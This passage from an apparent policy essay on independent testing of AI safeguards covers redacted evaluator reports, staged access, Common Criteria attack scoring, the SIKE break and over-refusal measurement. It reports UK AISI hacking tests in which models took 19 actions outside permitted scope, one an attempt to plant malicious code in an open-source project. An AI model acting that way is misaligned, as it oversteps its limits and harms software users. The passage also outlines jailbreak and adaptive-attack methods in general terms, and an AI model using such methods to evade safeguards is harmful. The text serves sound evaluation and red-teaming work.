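METR and OpenAI agreed in advance that METR could publish the general scope and terms, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, though METR's private report had more than 100, and METR marked the passages it had to paraphrase. At the top of the report, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the text says so. Every redacted report should carry a statement like this so that readers know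 whether the people who saw the missing material think it matters.

METR also admits it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Any tester who depends on a company's goodwill for access has the same problem, whether or not the company pays them.

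Company staff who talk to outside evaluators can face pressure too. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

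Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both sides would still benefit if an agreement with an evaluator named the employees who may speak to the evaluator and the information they may share. Staff then wouldn't have to guess what is allowed, and the company couldn't easily object afterwards to a conversation it had authorized.

### Reasons for secrecy and ways around it

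Companies have good reasons to limit access. Published jailbreaks and detailed descriptions of filters can help criminals. Production logs contain private conversations. Transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models, and METR cites intellectual property as the reason for many of the redactions in its report.

Testing can itself be dangerous. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, describes hacking tests that UK AISI ran with internet access and with the cyber misuse filters switched off. In 122 runs across seven models, the institute found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. OpenAI said that two of the 19 involved one of its models and that it wants testing practices to keep pace with more capable models. UK AISI has since changed the security of its test environment.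 A company that provides a model without safeguards can reasonably ask where the model will run and who will monitor it.

None of these reasons justifies refusing all access, because each applies only to particular materials. A company can address them separately by granting access in stages. A tester might start with an exempt account on the ordinary product, receive separate guardrail verdicts after showing that it can keep them confidential, and use a helpful-only model only on a secured system. To protect private conversations, the company can release its test logs without customer data, since a defense claim normally rests on the tests. To protect trade secrets, it can have testers work on its premises, as METR did for six days.

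Researchers who test a company's system without an invitation need different protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that researchers who discover a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to tell the company, even though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose staff find jailbreaks professionally, so he has both experience and an interest in the outcome. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, ask companies to promise not to sue researchers acting in good faith or suspend their accounts. The promise not to suspend accounts matters more for everyday work, because a ban can cut off an adaptive attack before it is finished, and the attack's failure can then be mistaken for evidence that the defense works.

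Such promises need conditions, or anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. Requiring testers to register in advance, avoid targeting real people, and report their findings promptly and privately would exclude most impostors. But a company that knows which accounts are registered to testers could treat those accounts differently. Testers can guard against this by repeating some successful and some failed attacks from an ordinary account.

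Publication rights are easiest to agree on before anyone knows the result. A contract can let the company remove working attack texts, personal data and specified trade secrets, and delay publication for a fixed period while it repairs the fault. The tester should keep the right to report which version it tested, how much access and time it had, and the result, even if the defense failed.

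## Which check each kind of claim should have to pass

Other fields had to decide long ago what evidence a security claim needs. Common Criteria (2022) is the current version of an international standard that laboratories use to evaluate products such as smart cards and firewalls. It separates checking the developer's tests from attacking the product, so a product can't make up for failing one by passing the other.

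### How Common Criteria divides the work

Common Criteria (2017), an earlier edition of the evaluators' instructions, describes these jobs in detail. The evaluator reruns a sample of the developer's tests. If some results differ and the developer can't explain why, the evaluator may need to rerun more of the tests. The evaluator also writes new tests, such as tests of unusual features that "may feature strongly in marketing literature". In a separate vulnerability analysis, the evaluator looks for weaknesses that might affect the product and tries to exploit them.

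For an AI defense, the equivalents are rerunning the authors' code and building an adaptive attack. The standard combines the jobs into seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs):

| Level | Developer's tests that the evaluator reruns | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | None; the evaluator writes new tests | Basic |
| EAL2 and EAL3 | A sample | Basic |
| EAL4 | A sample | Enhanced-basic |
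| EAL5 | A sample | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A sample | High |
| EAL7 | All | High |

Even an EAL1 evaluation, which is meant to be cheap and can be done without the developer's help, includes an attempt to break in. By contrast, the most demanding conference badge requires a rerun, and no badge requires a new attack.

### Scoring an attack

Evaluators grade a successful attack by adding up points for what it required:

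| What the attack required | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (known to a few insiders) |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (a month or more, or at least 100 copies) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several custom-made kinds) |

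If the easiest successful attack scores 9 or less, the product gets no rating. A score of 10 to 13 means the product resists basic attackers, 14 to 19 enhanced-basic, 20 to 24 moderate, and 25 or more high. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, uses the same ranges.

Even well-defended AI systems score poorly on this scale. UK AISI's testers needed about seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for the more resistant models they described. The scale assigns 6 points for an expert's work, 1 for under a day of access, and none for the time or ordinary equipment. The total of 7 is too low for any rating. If the testers also needed confidential information about the safeguards, the total would be at least 10, which is the minimum for a "basic" rating.

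For attacks that rarely work, the standard converts the probability of success into time. In one example, users choose a four-digit code with no repeated digits or simple sequences, and a locking feature limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour. Guessing the code takes 2,513 attempts on average, or about 42 hours, so this protection scores 1 point. At the same speed, a jailbreak that works once in a thousand independent tries would take only about 17 hours, so an attack success rate of 0.1% by itself earns no points for time.

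These scores are only a rough guide for AI. Common Criteria states that its values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. The points for expertise look especially doubtful now that AI agents can do part of an expert's work. Under the standard, a second evaluator should also get the same overall result from the same test. But a language model's answers vary, and judges disagree about which ones are harmful. An AI version would need repeated runs, a stated tolerance and an agreed definition of harm.

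atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) lists new requirements for products built from separate components. Evaluators must confirm that the evaluated version of one component is installed in the evaluated version of the other and look for weaknesses in the combination. A guardrail needs the same checks, because testing it with one model doesn't show how it will perform with another.

### What competitions in cryptography add

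When cryptographers choose a new algorithm, they rely heavily on public attempts to break the candidates. NIST chose the encryption standard AES this way between 1997 and 2000, after outside experts and rival teams had attacked 15 published designs.

NIST later ran a similar process for algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. One candidate, SIKE, used a method proposed in 2011. It had just advanced to the fourth round in July 2022 when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke it with an ordinary computer. The smallest proposed version was supposed to be about as hard to break as AES-128, which has 2^128 possible keys. According to Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, their program broke that version in less than an hour on one processor core and the largest in about 20 hours. It also took under five minutes to solve a reduced version for which Microsoft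 had offered $50,000.

Others could check the break quickly because Castryck and Decru published their program. NCC Group, a security company, rebuilt the attack in different software and described how in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*.

The researchers who broke SIKE also identified what made it vulnerable. Their attack relies on extra information that the two parties exchange, according to the abstract quoted in *SIKE Broken* (Schneier, 2022). Feisty Duck's *The End of SIDH and SIKE* reported that some related schemes remained safe. People who break an AI defense should likewise explain which feature failed, so that other developers can check whether their defenses share it.

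SIKE shows that a claim can survive years of expert scrutiny and still be false. But the process worked, since the break came before NIST had made SIKE a standard. SoS-VO's *Post-quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out by Single-Core PC and 1 Hour* adds that SIKE was the second candidate broken that year. NIST had avoided depending on one idea, and the same article reports that the attack didn't affect the four algorithms NIST had already selected, which use different mathematics.

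AI defenses lack much of what made these competitions informative. An attacker who recovers a secret key has clearly succeeded, and designers state how much computation that should take. The candidates change little between rounds, and many specialists attack the same few. AI defenses are more numerous, and commercial ones can change every few months. A contest could freeze a handful of defenses and pay people to break them, but the results would soon be out of date.

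### Current proposals for AI

Beyer and colleagues focus on measurement noise. They want papers to report confidence intervals. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, for example, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. They also ask researchers to use whole datasets and compare attacks at equal budgets. When they scored more than five million responses with two common judges, the attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. They recommend checking about 100 examples by hand for each new attack or defense. These measures would make published figures more reliable, but they don't require anyone except a defense's own authors to attack it.

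AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* first asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. It then asks them to describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular retests, and explain why all this is sufficient, ideally in a public version with sensitive details removed. AISI's follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, gives an example of such an argument, which uses attack tests to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards.

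Under these principles, third parties may either gather evidence themselves or assess what the developer gathered. Assessment alone is not enough to verify a claim about determined attackers. A reviewer of JBShield's adaptive attack could have confirmed that the attack failed without discovering that one that lowered just one of the detector's scores would succeed.

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for grading audits, unlike Common Criteria, which uses points to grade the attacker. The levels range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AVERI alongside the proposal to promote such audits.

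Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), this level involves some outside testing with limited access, much like what leading companies already arrange. As a baseline, it would mainly affect companies that do less. Higher levels would help detect missing or altered records, but an auditor with excellent access can still run a weak attack. A defense claim therefore needs to include both the depth of the audit and the strength of the attackers.

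EU law requires some testing, but generally not by outsiders. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but doesn't say that someone else must do it. Fortune reports that some people read the Act and its code of practice as implying independent auditors. The Act also requires a "conformity assessment" for high-risk uses, such as decisions about loans. Providers can do this assessment themselves for most of these uses, although Fortune describes it as external. None of these rules requires researchers to have others attack a defense before they publish a paper about it.

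### A minimum check for each claim

Taken together, the standards and the record of broken defenses support matching the check to the claim:

| Claim | Minimum check by outsiders | What to release | Wording that a pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These responses contained x% successes" | Recount the complete log and compare the judge with human labels | Prompts, responses, verdicts, discarded runs, the judge's instructions and the human labels | "Outsiders found that x% of these responses met our definition of harm, within y points" |
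| "This code gives x%" | Rerun the code with several random seeds | Code, data, exact models, settings and the results of all the authors' runs | "Outsiders ran our code with the same attacks and got between a% and b%" |
| "This resists attackers with access A and budget B" | Build new attacks aimed at the defense, using at least that access and budget | The full design and a working system with access A; afterward, the attackers' log | "On this date, outsiders with access A and budget B attacked this version and succeeded on x% of requests" |
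| "No attack of this kind can succeed" | Check the proof, its assumptions and the software | The theorem, proof, code and everything that users must configure correctly | "Under these assumptions, no attack of this kind can succeed against this version" |

None of these checks justifies calling a defense "secure" without qualification. If a claim doesn't specify the attacker, readers should assume one who has read the paper, has any code the authors released, and can spend as much as an ordinary research group.

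Under this scheme, JBShield could still report the drop from 61% to 2% and say that evaluators had confirmed it by running the released code on stored attack prompts. But it couldn't claim to resist attackers who know its design until someone other than its developers had tried to break it.

A low-effort attack could formally satisfy the third row, so the attackers should first show that their method works on the undefended model and on a defense known to be weak. They should also try attacks that work in different ways. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a defense that trains a model against GCG. It held up fairly well against other attacks that, like GCG, are designed to force a fixed opening such as "Sure, here", but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which rewords the whole request.

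The defense's authors shouldn't choose the attackers alone or be able to block the results, but they should answer technical questions so the attackers don't waste their budget on installation problems. Authors also need to keep attacking their own work. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety processes but don't replace them.

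An attack that requires more than B doesn't refute the claim, but the attackers should still report it. Common Criteria evaluators do this for weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit, which they call residual vulnerabilities. A buyer who faces stronger attackers than the developer assumed needs to know about these weaknesses.

### Harm to ordinary use

Every claim that a defense lowers the attack success rate should come with a measurement of how the defense affects the model's responses to harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues find that many defense papers test only the model's general abilities, which can remain intact even when the model refuses far too much.

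A good test question sounds alarming but is plainly innocent, such as how to pop a balloon by stabbing it. A request for a realistic phishing email from someone who wants to learn the warning signs is less useful, because developers disagree about whether a model should answer it. The test takes little compute, since each question needs only one response. One existing collection has 1,306 suitable questions. If a model refuses 2% of them, the margin of error is less than one percentage point.

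For an agent, testers should also measure how many ordinary tasks it completes with and without the defense. As with CaMeL, the safety and usefulness figures must come from the same settings.

### When to test again

Changing the model, the guardrail or the system prompt calls for a new test, even if the developer considers the change an improvement.

ETSI warns that people refine and share attacks, so a system that once resisted highly capable attackers may later resist only basic ones. Under the points system, this can happen abruptly. If an expert needs a month to break a defense using public information, unlimited access and standard equipment, the attack scores 10, and the defense counts as resisting basic attackers. Once the expert publishes a program that anyone can run in an afternoon, the score falls to zero.

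Companies should retest at regular intervals, and also whenever a significant new attack or a much better attacking model appears. Repeating old attacks can reveal whether an update has reopened a known vulnerability, but testing a claim about current attackers requires a new adaptive attack. Academic authors often move on to other work and can't retest every defense they have published. For their papers, a clear test date and a link to later attacks would at least help readers see that the result may be out of date.

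### Objections to stricter checks

Stricter checks could shut out small research groups, an objection Beyer and colleagues raise to their own proposals. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per request, so larger test sets would favor wealthy laboratories. Beyer and colleagues also point out that 50 requests were enough to show convincingly that one family of adaptive attacks worked.

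Small tests are enough to confirm a large effect, and the checks in the table's first two rows are practical. Reading 100 responses at two minutes each takes under three and a half hours, and AI agents can do many reruns. If a check is skipped, later researchers must rebuild the experiment before they can compare anything with it.

An adaptive attack costs much more, but a small group can avoid needing one by making a narrower claim, as long as reviewers still accept such papers. If reviewers insist on the broader claim, conferences or funders should help pay for the attacks.

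The second worry is that publishing attacks helps criminals. For a research defense that nobody uses, the risk is usually small, and publishing the attack lets others confirm the break in minutes, as happened with SIKE. Jailbreaks can be riskier because a text that defeats one defense may also work on a commercial product. The researchers who broke the defense can then delay publishing the working texts, as testers of commercial systems do, and let a few independent reviewers confirm the break in the meantime.

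There may also be too few skilled attackers. Nasr and colleagues note that large-scale human testing is expensive and that testers differ in ability. Automated agents can run a minimum test on every defense, so skilled attackers can work on the most widely used defenses and a random sample of the rest.

Suppose a conference accepts 40 papers that claim resistance to adaptive attacks, and each takes a team two weeks to test. Testing all 40 would take 80 team-weeks, while testing ten at random would take 20. Authors wouldn't know in advance which papers the conference would pick, so they would all have a reason to attack their own defenses seriously. A random sample would also provide an unbiased estimate of how often such defenses fail, which the 2020 study of image classifiers could not provide. The other 30 papers shouldn't say that outsiders tested their claims. This plan depends on finding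 enough capable people, many of whom work for the companies whose products need testing.

Demanding tests might discourage researchers from publishing a partly effective defense, such as a filter, if they expect someone to declare it "broken". Common Criteria deals with this by giving partial credit. A product that falls to an attack rated at 21 points fails a claim to resist highly capable attackers, but it can still qualify as resisting moderate ones. Reports on AI defenses should do the same by stating what a successful attack required and which narrower claims remain true. Researchers would then lose little from testing unless they had claimed more than their defense could do.
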